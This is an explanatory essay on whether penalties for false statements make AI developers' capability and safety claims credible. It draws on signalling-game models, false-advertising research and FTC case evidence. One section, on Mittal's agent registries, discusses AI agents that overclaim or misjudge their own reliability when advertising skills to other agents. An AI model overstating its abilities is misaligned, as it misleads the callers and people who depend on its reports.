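# Whether penalties for false statements make AI capability and safety claims credible

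## Why an unverified claim may tell its audience nothing

AI developers publish claims about how well their models perform, how dangerous the models could be, and what precautions the company took before release. Customers, investors and regulators act on these claims, usually without any practical way to check them. The developer, which knows the truth, is the claimant, and those who must decide what to believe are its audience. Economists have studied such situations since the 1970s, and their main lesson is that a claim informs its audience only if making it falsely would leave the speaker worse off than making it truthfully. A penalty for false statements can create that difference, depending on the size of the penalty, the chance of catching a lie, and the honesty of whoever does the checking.

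The cost of checking a claim depends heavily on the kind of claim. A capability claim, such as "it scores 74% on this test", is usually the cheapest to check. If the test is public and the model is on sale, an outsider can rerun the questions for the price of the computing and some staff time. But the outsider still cannot see which settings the developer chose to get its number, how many attempts it discarded, or whether the questions had leaked into the training data.

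A safety claim, such as "the model gives no serious help with weapons", is much harder to check. The checker needs specialists who know what serious help would look like, and often a version of the model without its safeguards, which only the developer can supply. Even then, failing to find such help does not prove that the model never gives it. The developer has the same difficulty, so it may know more than everyone else and still not be certain.

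A compliance claim, such as "we followed our own safety framework" (the company's published rules for testing and containing its models), concerns events inside the company. The staff involved know what happened, but anyone else needs records and interviews, which require the company's cooperation, a legal power to compel it, or an insider willing to talk. In *Finding Ways to Credibly Signal the Benignness of AI Development and Deployment*, the policy researcher Miles Brundage argues that outsiders need high confidence that a developer's statements about risks, precautions and uses are complete and accurate. Providing that confidence is hard, he writes, partly because AI has so many uses and partly because the evidence may expose trade secrets, private data or security weaknesses.

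### The game and its possible outcomes

A signalling game is the simplest model of this situation, and *Signaling Games* (Sobel, 2007) gives the standard version. Chance determines a fact, called the claimant's "type", which only the claimant learns. The claimant then sends a message, and the audience revises its beliefs and acts. Both sides know the probability of each type, and the audience starts with those probabilities as its beliefs.

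Suppose a developer gains $100 million (V) if its audience fully believes its model is safe. The gain is proportional to belief, so a developer whose audience thinks its model is 50% likely to be safe gains $50 million. Half of these developers have safe models, half have unsafe ones, and each knows which it has.

Credibility is the probability that a rational audience gives to a claim after hearing it, and Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, says how to compute it. Suppose every safe developer announces "our model is safe", and a share *s* of the unsafe ones announce the same. Among 200 developers there are then 100 true announcements and 100*s* false ones, so the credibility of the announcement is

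100 / (100 + 100*s*) = 1 / (1 + *s*).

Credibility is 1 if no unsafe developer lies, 0.8 if a quarter of them lie, and 0.5 if they all lie. The audience's belief was already 0.5 before any developer made a claim.

To predict what share of unsafe developers will lie, game theorists look for an equilibrium, a pattern of behaviour in which no player can do better by changing course alone and the audience's beliefs match what developers do. In a separating equilibrium, safe and unsafe developers say different things, so the audience can tell them apart. If they all say the same thing, the equilibrium is called pooling, and the audience learns nothing from the claim. In partial pooling, only some unsafe developers lie, so a claim of safety shifts the audience's beliefs but leaves some doubt.

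Now suppose that talk is cheap, meaning that a statement costs the speaker the same whether it is true or false. Separation cannot last because an unsafe developer earns nothing by admitting it is unsafe, but $100 million by copying the safe developers' announcement. Partial pooling fails for the same reason. Whenever one message is more credible than another, every developer prefers to send it, even if it is false for them. All messages in use must therefore have the same credibility, which can only be the original 50%. Safe developers then earn $50 million rather than $100 million because nobody can tell them from the rest.

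The argument depends on every developer wanting the same response. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Sobel and Crawford, 1982) studies speakers whose interests partly agree with the audience's, and finds that talk becomes more informative as those interests come closer. The speaker reports a range in which the truth lies, never the exact value. An example from *Lecture 4* (Wolitzky, 2024) shows why. The truth is 0, 1/4, 1/2 or 3/4, the audience wants its response to equal the truth, and the speaker wants a response 3/16 higher. If the audience believed exact reports, a speaker who knew the truth was 0 would say 1/4, because a response of 1/4 is only 1/16 from the speaker's ideal, while a response of 0 is 3/16 from it. The audience therefore can't trust exact reports, but a vaguer report of "lower half" or "upper half" can be credible, for suitable odds on the four values.

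A developer's private warning may be believable if the developer fears an accident as much as its regulator does. That shared fear doesn't make its public assurances of safety believable, because a developer always benefits from looking safer.

Comparisons are a narrower exception. Wolitzky describes a seller with two goods who profits equally from selling either. The buyer can believe this seller about which good is better, and in the worked example that raises the chance of a sale from 1/2 to 2/3. By the same logic, a developer might be believable about which of its two models is safer, though not about whether either is safe. But the seller has to be exactly indifferent between the goods, and Wolitzky doubts that the result would hold if the seller had even a slight preference.

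*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2008) cites experiments suggesting that people dislike lying even when they face no penalty for it. The cheap-talk model therefore probably underestimates individuals' honesty. It is much less clear how far this dislike affects a company statement that several departments have drafted and approved.

### Four sources of credibility

The oldest remedy is for the claimant to bear an unrecoverable cost in advance. *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) considers employers who can observe workers' education but not their ability. In its example, less able workers are worth 1 to an employer and abler workers are worth 2. A quantity *y* of education costs less able workers *y* and abler workers *y*/2. Employers pay 2 to anyone with at least *y*\* of education and 1 to everyone else. Less able workers forgo education if 2 − *y*\* is less than 1,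 and abler workers acquire *y*\* if 2 − *y*\*/2 is more than 1, so any threshold between 1 and 2 separates the groups.

This works only because education is harder for the less able. If it were equally hard for both groups, they would make the same choice and employers would learn nothing. That is a serious limitation for AI, since a testing laboratory presumably costs an unsafe developer about as much as a safe one. Separation also leaves abler workers worse off. If half the workers belong to each group, everyone would earn 1.5 without signalling, while an abler worker who signals always ends up with less than that after subtracting the cost of education.

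A claim can also be credible because the claimant shows evidence that nobody could produce if the claim were false. Sobel's *Signaling Games* gives the example of a pianist, who can prove by playing that she has at least a certain skill but cannot prove that she has no more, because listeners may suspect her of playing badly on purpose. Similarly, an AI developer can demonstrate that its model is able to do something, but a model's poor performance is only weak evidence that it cannot give serious help with weapons.

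Concern for its reputation can keep a claimant honest if it expects to speak again. *The Confidence Game* (2026) cites Sobel's 1985 result that a speaker in repeated dealings may be more honest in order to build credibility. This works only while the speaker gains more from future trust than from lying now. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) raises this problem in discussing how the United States could assure rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. An aggressive state could feign restraint until it held a decisive advantage and then break its word. A company that expects one product launch to decide its future faces a similar but milder temptation.

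The remaining source is a penalty that falls only on false claims. Let F be the penalty and *d* the detection probability, the chance that a false claim is both caught and punished. An unsafe developer that lies faces an expected penalty of *d*F. If audits never err, a safe developer that makes the same announcement faces no penalty, however large F is, and bears only the nuisance of the audit. If audits sometimes condemn true claims, safe developers face an expected penalty too. In a separating equilibrium nobody is penalized, because unsafe developers do not make the claim. How large *d*F has to be depends on V. Kartik treats random audits with penalties, on the model of tax enforcement, as one of several costs of lying that place real communication somewhere between cheap talk and proof.

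A signal can be credible even when it places no burden on honest senders. Biologists long argued the opposite under the Handicap Principle, which holds that a signal such as the peacock's train is honest because it burdens its bearer. Számadó, Zachar and colleagues (2023), in *Honesty in signalling games is maintained by trade-offs rather than costs*, proved for a general class of models that the burden on honest signallers in equilibrium does not affect whether honesty is stable. Stability depends on what a signaller would lose by cheating.

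An experiment with 196 students in Budapest supports the same conclusion. In *Condition-dependent trade-offs maintain honest signalling* (Számadó, Samu and Takács, 2022), "high-quality" and "low-quality" senders competed for a prize of 1,200 Hungarian forints, which a receiver wanted to give only to high-quality senders. In the condition where theory predicts honesty, the stronger signal cost low-quality senders 1,500 forints more than the weaker one, and high-quality senders only 200 more. Changing this difference between the two types affected reliability far more than changing what honest senders paid, and honesty remained very high even when high-quality senders received money for sending the signal. But the experimenters charged cheats automatically, so the result supports the logic of the payoffs without showing how well an imperfect auditor would do.

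Writers on AI policy often use a different classification, which comes from international relations. Quek's *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (2020) sorts signals by when the sender incurs the cost and whether that cost depends on what the sender later does. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) applied the resulting four kinds of signal to AI.

| Kind of cost | When the sender pays | Does later conduct matter? | CSET's example |
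|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | At once | No | Large investments in testing facilities |
| Reducible | At once | Yes, the sender can offset the cost over time | Investment in models whose workings people can interpret |
| Instalment | Later | No | Sustained verification of AI systems |
| Tied hands | Later | Yes, only a sender that backs down pays | Public commitments to test models |

A penalty for false statements most resembles a tied-hands signal. Patell and Guest note that the sender of such a signal incurs the cost only if it breaks its commitment. In Quek's experiments, high tied-hands costs made signals more credible but low ones did not, so a token fine may not increase an audience's trust.

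The resemblance is not exact, because tying one's hands secures a promise about the future. A company can sincerely say "We will follow our framework" in January and break that promise in June, after the management or its aims have changed. But "We followed our framework" is already true or false when the company says it, so an auditor has something fixed to check.

### Penalties for the statement and liability for the harm

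A developer may also have to pay when its model injures someone, which creates a different incentive from a penalty for lying. *Lying and Deception in Games* (Sobel, 2019) gives definitions that help to separate the two. A lie is a statement that the speaker believes to be false, given the accepted meaning of the words, even if the audience doesn't believe it. Deception means leaving the audience with beliefs further from the truth than another available message would have. Damage means leading the audience to a worse decision than it would otherwise have made.

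A developer can lie without deceiving its audience. Under pooling, every unsafe developer in the running example lies, but none deceives if the audience would put the probability that it is safe at 50% whatever it heard. When only a quarter of unsafe developers lie, the audience puts that probability at 80% for each liar, whereas a confession would have lowered it to zero, so the liars also deceive. They do so even though the audience has made no mistake, since four in five of the safety announcements it hears are true.

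A developer can be penalized for a false safety claim before its model hurts anyone, whereas liability for harm depends on an injury and can apply even if the developer made no safety claim. Suppose an unsafe developer will release its model whatever it says, and expects to pay $30 million in compensation. It would owe the same amount whether it lied or kept quiet, so liability gives it no reason to keep quiet. This sort of liability may persuade companies to build fewer unsafe models, which would raise the audience's confidence before a developer makes any claim. But it makes the claim itself more informative only if the claim attracts extra users and so adds to the harm, or if an injury exposes a lie that auditors had missed.

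Sobel defines a lie by what the speaker believes, but suggests that an objective standard of truth would suit laws against lying better. Under Sobel's definition, a developer that calls its model safe because careful tests missed a dangerous ability has not lied. Under an objective standard, it would still pay F, so a company that knows its tests are fallible would have to consider that risk before making even a sincere claim.

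## How an expected penalty makes a claim informative

A fine deters lying only if it is large compared with the gain from the lie, which depends on how many other claimants are lying. In *False Advertising* (2017; published in the *RAND Journal of Economics* in 2018), Rhodes and Wilson modeled this for a firm that advertises to rational buyers and found two thresholds for the expected penalty. Below the lower threshold, a penalty does not make claims more believable. Above the upper one, nobody lies. Between them, some low-quality firms lie and others do not, so a claim gives buyers some evidence of high quality, but not proof.

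### The model and its two thresholds

One firm sells one product, whose quality is low (L) with probability *x* and high (H) otherwise. Only the firm knows the quality, and both qualities cost the same to produce. Each buyer wants at most one unit and values it at its quality plus an amount that depends on how well the product suits that buyer.

A policymaker first commits to a penalty for false advertising and announces it. The firm then learns its product's quality, sets a price and claims, at no cost, that the quality is high or low. Buyers see the price and the claim, take the penalty into account, and decide whether to buy. Finally, the policymaker checks the claim and fines the firm if it advertised a low-quality product as high-quality. Rhodes and Wilson treat the penalty as a single number, but they note that if the policymaker checks only some claims, this number is the expected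 penalty, *d*F, which is the probability of detection times the fine.

Let π(*q*) be the firm's profit when buyers expect quality *q* and the firm charges the best price for that expectation. Let *q̄* be the average quality, *x*L + (1 − *x*)H. A high-quality firm always claims high quality. Proposition 1 of the paper describes what a low-quality firm does:

- If *d*F is at most π(*q̄*) − π(L), it always claims high quality.
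- If *d*F is at least π(H) − π(L), it never does.
- If *d*F lies between these values, it lies with a probability *y* at which lying and honesty pay the same: π(*q*ₑ) − *d*F = π(L). Here *q*ₑ is the quality that buyers expect when they hear a claim of high quality, which is (*xy*L + (1 − *x*)H) / (1 − *x* + *xy*).

The upper threshold is the most a firm could gain by lying, which is the difference between the profit of a firm whose claim buyers fully believe and the profit of one that admits to low quality. No firm would lie if the expected penalty were higher than that. The lower threshold is what a firm gains by lying when every low-quality firm lies. Buyers then ignore the claim and expect average quality, which is still better than low quality, so a low-quality firm still gains by lying. If the expected penalty is smaller than that gain, every low-quality firm lies.

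Between the thresholds, some low-quality firms lie and others don't. If none lied, buyers would trust every claim, and a lie would earn more than the expected penalty. If they all lied, a lie would earn less than the expected penalty, so they would stop. The share of liars settles where a lie earns as much as the expected penalty. This can happen without firms choosing at random. If they differ slightly in their chance of getting caught or in how much they mind lying, those with the least to lose will lie and the others won't.

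Rhodes and Wilson reach a single prediction only by assuming that buyers who hear a claim of high quality infer nothing more from the firm's price. Without that assumption, many outcomes are possible. When they let high quality cost slightly more to produce, one common rule for choosing among equilibria selects a different outcome between the thresholds, in which high-quality firms prove their quality by charging so much that a liar, who also expects the fine, would not profit from copying them. False claims then survive only below the lower threshold, where they persuade nobody. The thresholds don't change, but partial lying depends on honest claimants having no other way to prove themselves. That condition seems to hold reasonably well for AI safety claims, since most of the expensive steps a safe developer could take to stand out would cost an unsafe one about as much.

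### The running example with a penalty

In the running example, if a share *s* of unsafe developers lie, each lie earns 100 / (1 + *s*) million dollars before any penalty. A lie would earn $50 million if they all lied and $100 million if no others did, so these are the two thresholds. Between them, setting what a lie earns equal to the expected penalty gives

*s* = 100 / *d*F − 1.

At an expected penalty of $75 million, a third of unsafe developers lie, and a claim of safety has a credibility of 75%. The table shows other cases, with amounts in millions of dollars. Its last column assumes that regulators catch and punish one lie in ten.

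| Expected penalty (*d*F) | Share of unsafe developers that lie | Credibility of the claim | Safe developer earns | Unsafe developer earns | Fine (F) if *d* is 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | All | 50% | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| 25 | All | 50% | 50 | 25 | 250 |
| 50 | All | 50% | 50 | 0 | 500 |
| 60 | Two-thirds | 60% | 60 | 0 | 600 |
| 75 | One-third | 75% | 75 | 0 | 750 |
| 90 | One-ninth | 90% | 90 | 0 | 900 |
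| 100 | None | 100% | 100 | 0 | 1,000 |

With detection this poor, a $400 million fine would take money from liars without making claims any more informative to the audience. Claims become informative only when the fine exceeds $500 million, and full separation requires $1 billion. The American false advertising settlements that Rhodes and Wilson list include $21 million from the yogurt maker Dannon and $40 million from the shoe company Skechers, though those companies may have gained much less than $100 million from their claims.

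Between the thresholds, credibility equals the expected penalty divided by the gain from being believed, *d*F/V, regardless of the share of developers with safe models. If only one developer in ten had a safe model, an expected penalty of $75 million would still produce a credibility of 75%, because only one unsafe developer in 27 would lie. The share does affect the lower threshold, which would be $10 million if one developer in ten had a safe model and $90 million if nine in ten did. An audience that already trusts most developers therefore learns nothing from their claims unless the expected penalty is close to the gain from being believed.

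In the calculation, a liar keeps the gain after paying the fine. *Toward Explanatory Equilibrium* (2026), a paper about AI agents whose proposals face audits, has a similar deterrence condition in which a caught liar also loses the gain. Ignoring the cost of preparing a report, deterrence then requires *d*(V + F) to be at least V. In the running example, the fine needed to deter all lying falls from $1 billion to $900 million if regulators catch 10% of lies, and from $200 million to $100 million if they catch half. Taking back the gain lowers the required fine by $100 million at any detection rate, which is a small part of the total when detection is rare. The paper's payoff formulas also imply that false reports need less deterrence when they are expensive to prepare, although the printed condition has the sign of that cost reversed.

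Safe developers benefit from the penalty without paying it. Above the lower threshold, each extra million dollars of expected penalty raises a safe developer's earnings by a million, because the audience trusts its claim more. A developer that does not yet know whether its next AI model will be safe earns an average of $50 million with no penalty, $25 million with an expected penalty of $50 million, and $50 million again with one of $100 million. Rhodes and Wilson prove more generally that a firm that has not yet learned its quality is worst off at exactly the lower threshold, where it risks fines and gains no credibility. Such a firm does best under a penalty that ends lying, unless even the low-quality product is good enough for every buyer to want it. So an industry might sensibly ask for severe penalties before its members know how their products will turn out, and oppose them afterwards.

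### Rarer lies and more persuasive ones

Raising the expected penalty from $60 million to $90 million cuts the share of unsafe developers that lie from two-thirds to one-ninth. It also raises the credibility of each remaining lie from 60% to 90%, so anyone who relies on one is more misled than before.

*Advertising as Information* (Nelson, 1974) makes a related argument about laws against mislabelling the fabric in clothes. Without such a law, shoppers disbelieve any label that a manufacturer would gain by faking, so false labels fool few people. Once the state enforces a law moderately well, shoppers start to believe labels, which makes lying worthwhile for some manufacturers. Nelson concluded that moderate enforcement is sure to produce deception. Preventing it would require enforcement so vigorous that nobody gains from breaking the law, which Nelson thought would cost more than it was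 worth.

To quantify Nelson's point in the running example, we can measure deception as how far lies raise the audience's belief above its initial 50%, added up over all the liars. This total is zero at an expected penalty of $50 million, because claims don't change the audience's belief, and at $100 million, because nobody lies. It is highest at about $71 million, where 41 of every 100 unsafe developers lie and the audience thinks each of them is 71% likely to be safe.

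But the same penalty has made the other 59 stop claiming to be safe, so the audience knows their models are unsafe. The average probability it assigns to an unsafe developer being safe has therefore fallen from 50% to 29%, and keeps falling as the penalty rises. Nelson also accepted that laws against false labels, though they may increase deception, let shoppers learn things from labels that they could not otherwise have learned.

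Nelson also describes a second source of deception, which models with fully rational buyers do not cover. Most consumers are not lawyers, and some assume that the law forbids statements it allows. Broadening the law may not help, because people then assume that it covers even more. For example, if a government began to punish false statements in published safety reports, customers might trust an executive's remarks in an interview just as much, though the law might not cover them.

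The danger of deception is greatest for claims that buyers cannot check themselves. Nelson separates qualities that a buyer can inspect before purchase, such as the style of a dress, from qualities that appear only in use, such as the taste of canned tuna. In the first half of 1965, the US Federal Trade Commission found 58 advertisements deceptive about product quality, all concerning qualities that appear only in use. An AI model's score on a public test is closer to a quality that buyers can inspect before purchase. A claim that the model gives no serious help with weapons is harder to check than the taste of tuna, since most customers could use the model for years without learning whether the claim is true.

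#### When developers can choose to be safe

So far the share of safe developers has been fixed, but Rhodes and Wilson also consider a firm that starts with low quality and can pay to upgrade. Without a penalty, the firm never upgrades, because buyers cannot tell the difference and so will not pay more for higher quality. With a penalty below the upper threshold, a high-quality firm earns *d*F more than a low-quality one, so the firm upgrades if upgrading costs less than *d*F. A penalty for false statements can therefore improve products as well as claims, an effect that the previous section attributed only to liability for harm.

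A higher expected penalty can increase the number of false claims. Suppose that 200 developers start with unsafe AI models. Twenty could make them safe for less than $60 million each, another hundred for between $60 million and $70 million, and the remaining eighty only for several hundred million. With an expected penalty of $60 million, 20 developers make their models safe, and about 13 of the other 180 falsely claim to have done so. With an expected penalty of $70 million, 120 make their models safe. Because a larger share of safety claims would then be true, more unsafe developers can profit from lying, until about 51 of the remaining 80 make false claims.

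False claims have almost quadrupled, but true ones have increased sixfold, so the credibility of a claim has risen from 60% to 70%. Rhodes and Wilson prove that in this version of the model, a higher penalty always raises the expected quality behind a claim, even when it also increases lying. A regulator that judged its penalties by counting lies could therefore wrongly conclude that they had failed.

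### When tolerating some lies helps buyers

Rhodes and Wilson find that a penalty weak enough to allow some lying can leave buyers better off than one that ends it. In their numerical example, a low-quality product is worth 0 and a high-quality one 1.5, both are equally likely, and buyers' valuations are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

An expected penalty of 1.25 ends all lying. Buyers then fully trust a claim of high quality, so a firm with a high-quality product charges 1.5. Everyone buys, and the average buyer gains 0.5. A firm with a low-quality product admits it and charges 0.5. Half of the buyers accept, for an average gain of 0.125 across all buyers. Across both cases, the average gain is 0.3125.

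If the policymaker lowers the expected penalty to 0.75, half of low-quality firms lie. Buyers who hear a claim of high quality now expect a quality of only 1, so a firm that makes the claim can charge only 1. Buyers of a high-quality product save 0.5 each. Buyers who believe a lie lose 0.5 on average, whereas they would have gained 0.125 from an honest firm. But true claims are twice as common as lies, so the gain outweighs the loss. Buyers' average benefit rises to about 0.406, which is 30% more than with no lying and about 6% more than with a penalty so low that every low-quality firm lies.

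Buyers benefit here because a monopolist can charge nearly the full value of its quality when everyone believes its claims, but has to charge less when buyers partly doubt them. Rhodes and Wilson find that tolerating some false claims is most attractive when both qualities are fairly good and high quality is common. They suggest that this might justify an Australian fine of only A$6 million against the maker of Nurofen, which sold four "specific" painkillers at twice the price of an effectively identical standard one. The strategy earned A$45 million by one estimate, but caused no physical harm. They obtain similar results for total welfare, since monopolists sell too little and a lie leads a low-quality firm to sell more.

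The case for tolerating some false claims weakens as the bad product becomes more harmful. If a low-quality product in the example were worth −2 rather than 0, so that nobody should accept it even for free, buyers would do best when one-sixth of low-quality firms lie, rather than one-half. With some other patterns of demand, such as normally distributed valuations, there is no case for tolerance if the product is bad enough. Rhodes and Wilson name particularly damaging or unsafe products as cases where buyers do best when nobody lies.

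The difficulty is even greater for AI safety claims, because buyers in the model suffer all the harm themselves, whereas an AI system that helped someone make a weapon would mostly hurt people who had never bought it. A regulator deciding whether to permit a release also gets no discount for doubting the developer. An audience that uses a claim only to make such a decision cannot lose from better information, since it could ignore that information.

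The result also depends on competition, though economists disagree about the direction. Rhodes and Wilson cite a model of two competing firms by Piccolo and colleagues (2015), in which buyers do best with no penalty because firms that look alike have to compete on price. Janssen and Roy (2019), in *Regulating Product Communication*, found that a higher fine for lying can reduce the market power of competing firms, which no longer need to signal quality through their prices. In their model, however, firms may disclose too much. Several companies compete to sell the most capable AI models, so there is no strong reason to expect the monopoly result to apply to them.

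### Whether buyers believed claims that were already illegal

These models predict that false claims can persuade people even when lying is illegal. Rao and Wang (2015), in *Demand for “Healthy” Products*, looked for evidence in American supermarkets. From 135 FTC cases about health claims, they kept four that involved well-established products with enough recorded purchases: Frosted Mini-Wheats cereal, Activia yogurt, the yogurt drink DanActive, and Airborne, a supplement marketed as protection against colds. Kellogg's had advertised Frosted Mini-Wheats as "clinically shown to improve kids' attentiveness by nearly 20%". Between August 2008 and December 2010, the FTC issued orders that made the companies drop these claims. The press reported the orders, and the companies kept selling the products.

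Rao and Wang used the purchase records of a panel of 40,000 to 60,000 households to compare sales before and after each order. Sales of similar products that few buyers would treat as substitutes, such as Quaker Oats for Frosted Mini-Wheats, did not drop significantly at the same time. Rao and Wang then estimated how households chose among brands, allowing for prices, advertising and rival products, and repeated the test with a false date for each order. Sales fell more after the real orders than after the false dates.

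The four products lost 12% to 67% of their monthly revenue, or $0.40 million to $3.82 million. For Frosted Mini-Wheats, the decline was sharpest among households that had never bought the cereal before the attentiveness claim began in January 2008. Regular customers, who presumably had other reasons to buy it, mostly kept buying it.

The penalty was small compared with the gain. Rao and Wang estimate that the claim brought Kellogg's $105 million in extra revenue over 32 months, and the company later paid $4 million into a fund to settle a class action. On those figures, the claim would have been profitable even if Kellogg's had known it would be caught, as long as it kept more than about 4% of the extra revenue as profit. This calculation leaves out any lasting loss of trust, and the $105 million is a rough estimate that assumes the claim caused the whole rise in the cereal's market share.

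The drop in sales is good evidence that the claims had influenced buyers, but it is a less exact measure of how much buyers had believed them. Each order removed a claim and told the public that it was misleading, and Rao and Wang cannot separate the two effects. If some shoppers stopped buying because they resented the deception, the drop overstates how much they had believed the claims. The television advertisements named in the FTC's complaint against Kellogg's had stopped before the order, although boxes with the claim were probably still on the shelves. The evidence for Activia is weaker, since the rival brand Yoplait lost even more market share over the same months. Rao and Wang suggest that doubts about Activia may have spread to Yoplait.

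The study also cannot show whether buyers were rational. Rational buyers who know that some health claims are false and naive buyers who believe everything they read would both buy more after seeing a claim and less after learning that it was a lie. If the audience in the running example believed every safety claim, a lie would always earn $100 million, and every unsafe developer would lie unless the expected penalty was at least that large. The upper threshold would stay the same, but moderate penalties below it would no longer reduce lying. A regulator that does not know how sceptical its audience is can therefore rely on a penalty at the upper threshold, but a smaller one might not reduce lying at all.

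Rao and Wang also found no systematic change in the four products' prices over the four months after the orders. If doubt forces firms to cut their prices, as in Rhodes and Wilson's argument for tolerance, the orders might have been expected to make these products cheaper. This is not a direct test, because the argument concerns how much buyers trust all such claims and the orders exposed only four. But the finding does not support the idea that buyers' distrust leads to lower prices.

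### AI agents that advertise to one another

The same condition also appears in work on AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own and increasingly delegate parts of them to other agents. In *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons*, Mittal (2026) considers open registries where agents list their skills. A listing gives a skill and how to request it, but not how often the agent succeeds, so an agent that summarizes contracts badly can publish the same listing as one that does it well.

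Mittal divides providers into two types, which succeed with probabilities *r*_L and *r*_H. Callers, the agents that hire providers, see only the listing, and they give more work or money to providers that seem more reliable. The gain from passing as reliable, *g*, is how much more a provider earns when callers think its reliability is *r*_H than when they think it is *r*_L. This gain is V in the running example and corresponds to Rhodes and Wilson's upper threshold.

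Under Mittal's first theorem, which applies the cheap-talk result, callers treat every provider as average when listings cost nothing and nobody verifies them. No provider will therefore pay to become more reliable, just as no firm upgrades in Rhodes and Wilson's model when the penalty is zero.

The second theorem adds a test that providers can pass to earn a credential. Passing costs a reliable provider *c*_H and an unreliable one *c*_H + *c*. A separating equilibrium exists if and only if *c*_H is at most *g*, so that the test is worth taking for reliable providers, and *c* is greater than *g* − *c*_H, so that it is not worth taking for unreliable ones. If passing costs reliable providers nothing, the condition becomes *c* > *g*. The same condition applies to a penalty that falls only on false claims, with *d*F in place of *c*.

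Mittal counts the difficulty of faking a test, direct penalties, and the loss of future business after exposure towards *c*. The loss of future business can be enough on its own. If callers catch an overclaiming provider with probability *p* in each period, and the provider values the next period's income at a fraction δ of current income, the expected loss is roughly *pg*δ/(1 − δ). With *p* at 10%, this exceeds *g* only if δ is above about 0.91. A provider that expects to stay in business would probably meet that condition, but one that can reappear under a new name would not, which is why Mittal assumes that identities last.

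The theorems also require providers to be risk-neutral and callers to revise their beliefs rationally. There must also be tasks with checkable answers that are harder for an unreliable agent than for a reliable one. Mittal accepts that the problem may have no solution at this level where no such tasks exist.

The second theorem covers only full separation, not the partial lying that Rhodes and Wilson find under weaker penalties. Mittal also ran a simulation in which reliable providers succeed 92% of the time and unreliable ones 55%. The share of providers that overclaimed fell abruptly from a majority to almost none as *c* passed *g*. The simulation used no language models, and Mittal chose every reliability figure in advance, so it illustrates the theorem but does not test it on real agents.

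The assumption that each provider knows its own type fits AI least well. Mittal worries mainly about agents that misjudge their own abilities and describe them with complete confidence. An agent that sincerely overrates itself is not weighing *c* against *g*, so a larger penalty will not make it tone down its claims. The penalty can work only through the agent's owner, who may decide to test the agent before listing it.

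## Exaggeration when claims come in degrees

In the two-type model, a developer could only call its system safe or admit that it was not. But many claims about AI are scores, risk levels or probabilities, which a developer can exaggerate by a little or a lot, and the penalty may grow with the exaggeration. When it does, almost every developer exaggerates, including those with excellent systems. A rational audience can often infer the truth by correcting for the exaggeration, but anyone who takes the numbers literally is deceived.

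In Kartik's model, the truth is a number between 0 and 1, and the claimant wants its audience to think the number is higher than it is. Every claim has a literal meaning, such as "my number is 0.8", and the claimant bears a lying cost that is lowest for a truthful claim and rises by a larger amount with each further step away from the truth. A regulator could create such a cost by catching a fixed share of false claims and making the penalty rise more than proportionally with the size of the lie.

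This kind of penalty is close to zero for a very small exaggeration, so if everyone told the truth and the audience believed them, each claimant could gain by exaggerating slightly. The audience anticipates this and discounts every claim. A claimant that told the truth would then look worse than it is, so it has to exaggerate to get the rating it deserves. Kartik compares this wasteful exaggeration to education in Spence's model.

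### A worked case

Suppose developers report their models' scores on a test. A developer's payoff is the score the audience believes its model has, minus a penalty of (*c*/2)(report − truth)², where *c* is the strength of the penalty.

If the audience subtracts a fixed amount from every report, one more point in the report raises its belief by one point. The same extra point raises the penalty by *c* times the current overstatement. The developer stops where the two are equal, so

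report = truth + 1/*c*.

Since every developer adds 1/*c*, the audience is right to subtract 1/*c*, and nobody has a reason to change course.

With *c* at 0.2, every developer adds five points to its true score. A developer whose model scores 70 reports 75, the audience concludes that the score is 70, and the developer incurs a penalty of 2.5 points. If it had reported 70, it would have avoided the penalty, but the audience would have put the score at 65. If it had reported 80, the audience would have put the score at 75, but the penalty would have risen to 10 points.

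Each developer therefore loses 2.5 points to the penalty without misleading anyone. A stronger penalty makes developers better off. Raising *c* to 0.4 halves both the overstatement, to 2.5 points, and each developer's loss, to 1.25 points. The rational audience learns the exact score in both cases.

This solution has to change near the bottom of a scale that starts at zero. A developer with a score of zero has no worse rival to distinguish itself from, so in the least wasteful equilibrium it tells the truth, and overstatement grows as the true score rises. With *c* at 0.2, overstatement reaches four points at a true score of about 4 and 4.9 points at about 15.

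The exaggeration occurs because the penalty is lenient towards small overstatements. If the penalty were at least one point for every point of overstatement, beginning with the first, honest reporting would be stable. But repeated runs of the same test often give slightly different scores, so a regulator that punished every small discrepancy would also punish honest developers.

### Bunching at the top of the scale

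Kartik proves that full separation is impossible in this model when the scale has a maximum, however strong the penalty. Each claimant has to exaggerate to distinguish itself from those just below it, and near the top there are no higher claims left to make. On a test with a maximum of 100, for example, a developer whose model scores 98 cannot report 103. In the equilibria that Kartik studies, the audience can infer the true scores of claimants below some cutoff from their inflated claims, while all those above it claim the maximum. If every claimant wants the highest rating it can get, those above the cutoff all send the same message and the audience cannot tell them apart.

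In the worked case, true scores are evenly spread between 0 and 100. Let *z* be the width of the range of true scores among developers that report 100. The audience believes these developers score 100 − *z*/2 on average. The weakest of them must do equally well by reporting 100 or by adding the usual 1/*c* to its true score. Reporting 100 raises the audience's estimate of its score by *z*/2 and raises its penalty from 1/(2*c*) to (*c*/2)*z*². Setting the gain equal to the extra penalty gives *z* = 1.618/*c*.

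| Strength of penalty (*c*) | Usual overstatement | Penalty usually paid | True scores reported as 100 | What the audience infers from "100" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 5 | Above 83.8 | 91.9 |
| 0.2 | 5 | 2.5 | Above 91.9 | 96.0 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1 | Above 96.8 | 98.4 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | Above 98.4 | 99.2 |

The group of developers reporting 100 shrinks as the penalty grows, but it never disappears. If *c* is 0.01 or less, every developer reports 100 and the audience learns nothing. The best developers lose most from this bunching. With *c* at 0.2, a developer whose model actually scores 100 reports that score, but the audience estimates it at 96.

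Bunching is likely to be a particular problem for safety claims because safety scales usually end in a label such as "lowest risk level". A developer whose model falls just short of that label has a strong reason to claim it anyway, so the audience cannot tell which models deserve it.

A longer scale makes claims more informative. Kartik, Ottaviani and Squintani (2007), in *Credulity, lies, and costly talk*, show that if the scale has no upper limit, there is an equilibrium that reveals every claimant's true position, even when the cost of lying is very small. A long but finite scale comes close to this. With *c* at 0.2, the top group covers about eight points whether the scale ends at 100 or at 1,000, which is about 8% of the shorter scale but less than 1% of the longer one. A regulator that wants to distinguish the best models may therefore gain more from a harder test than from a larger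 fine.

### Readers who take claims literally

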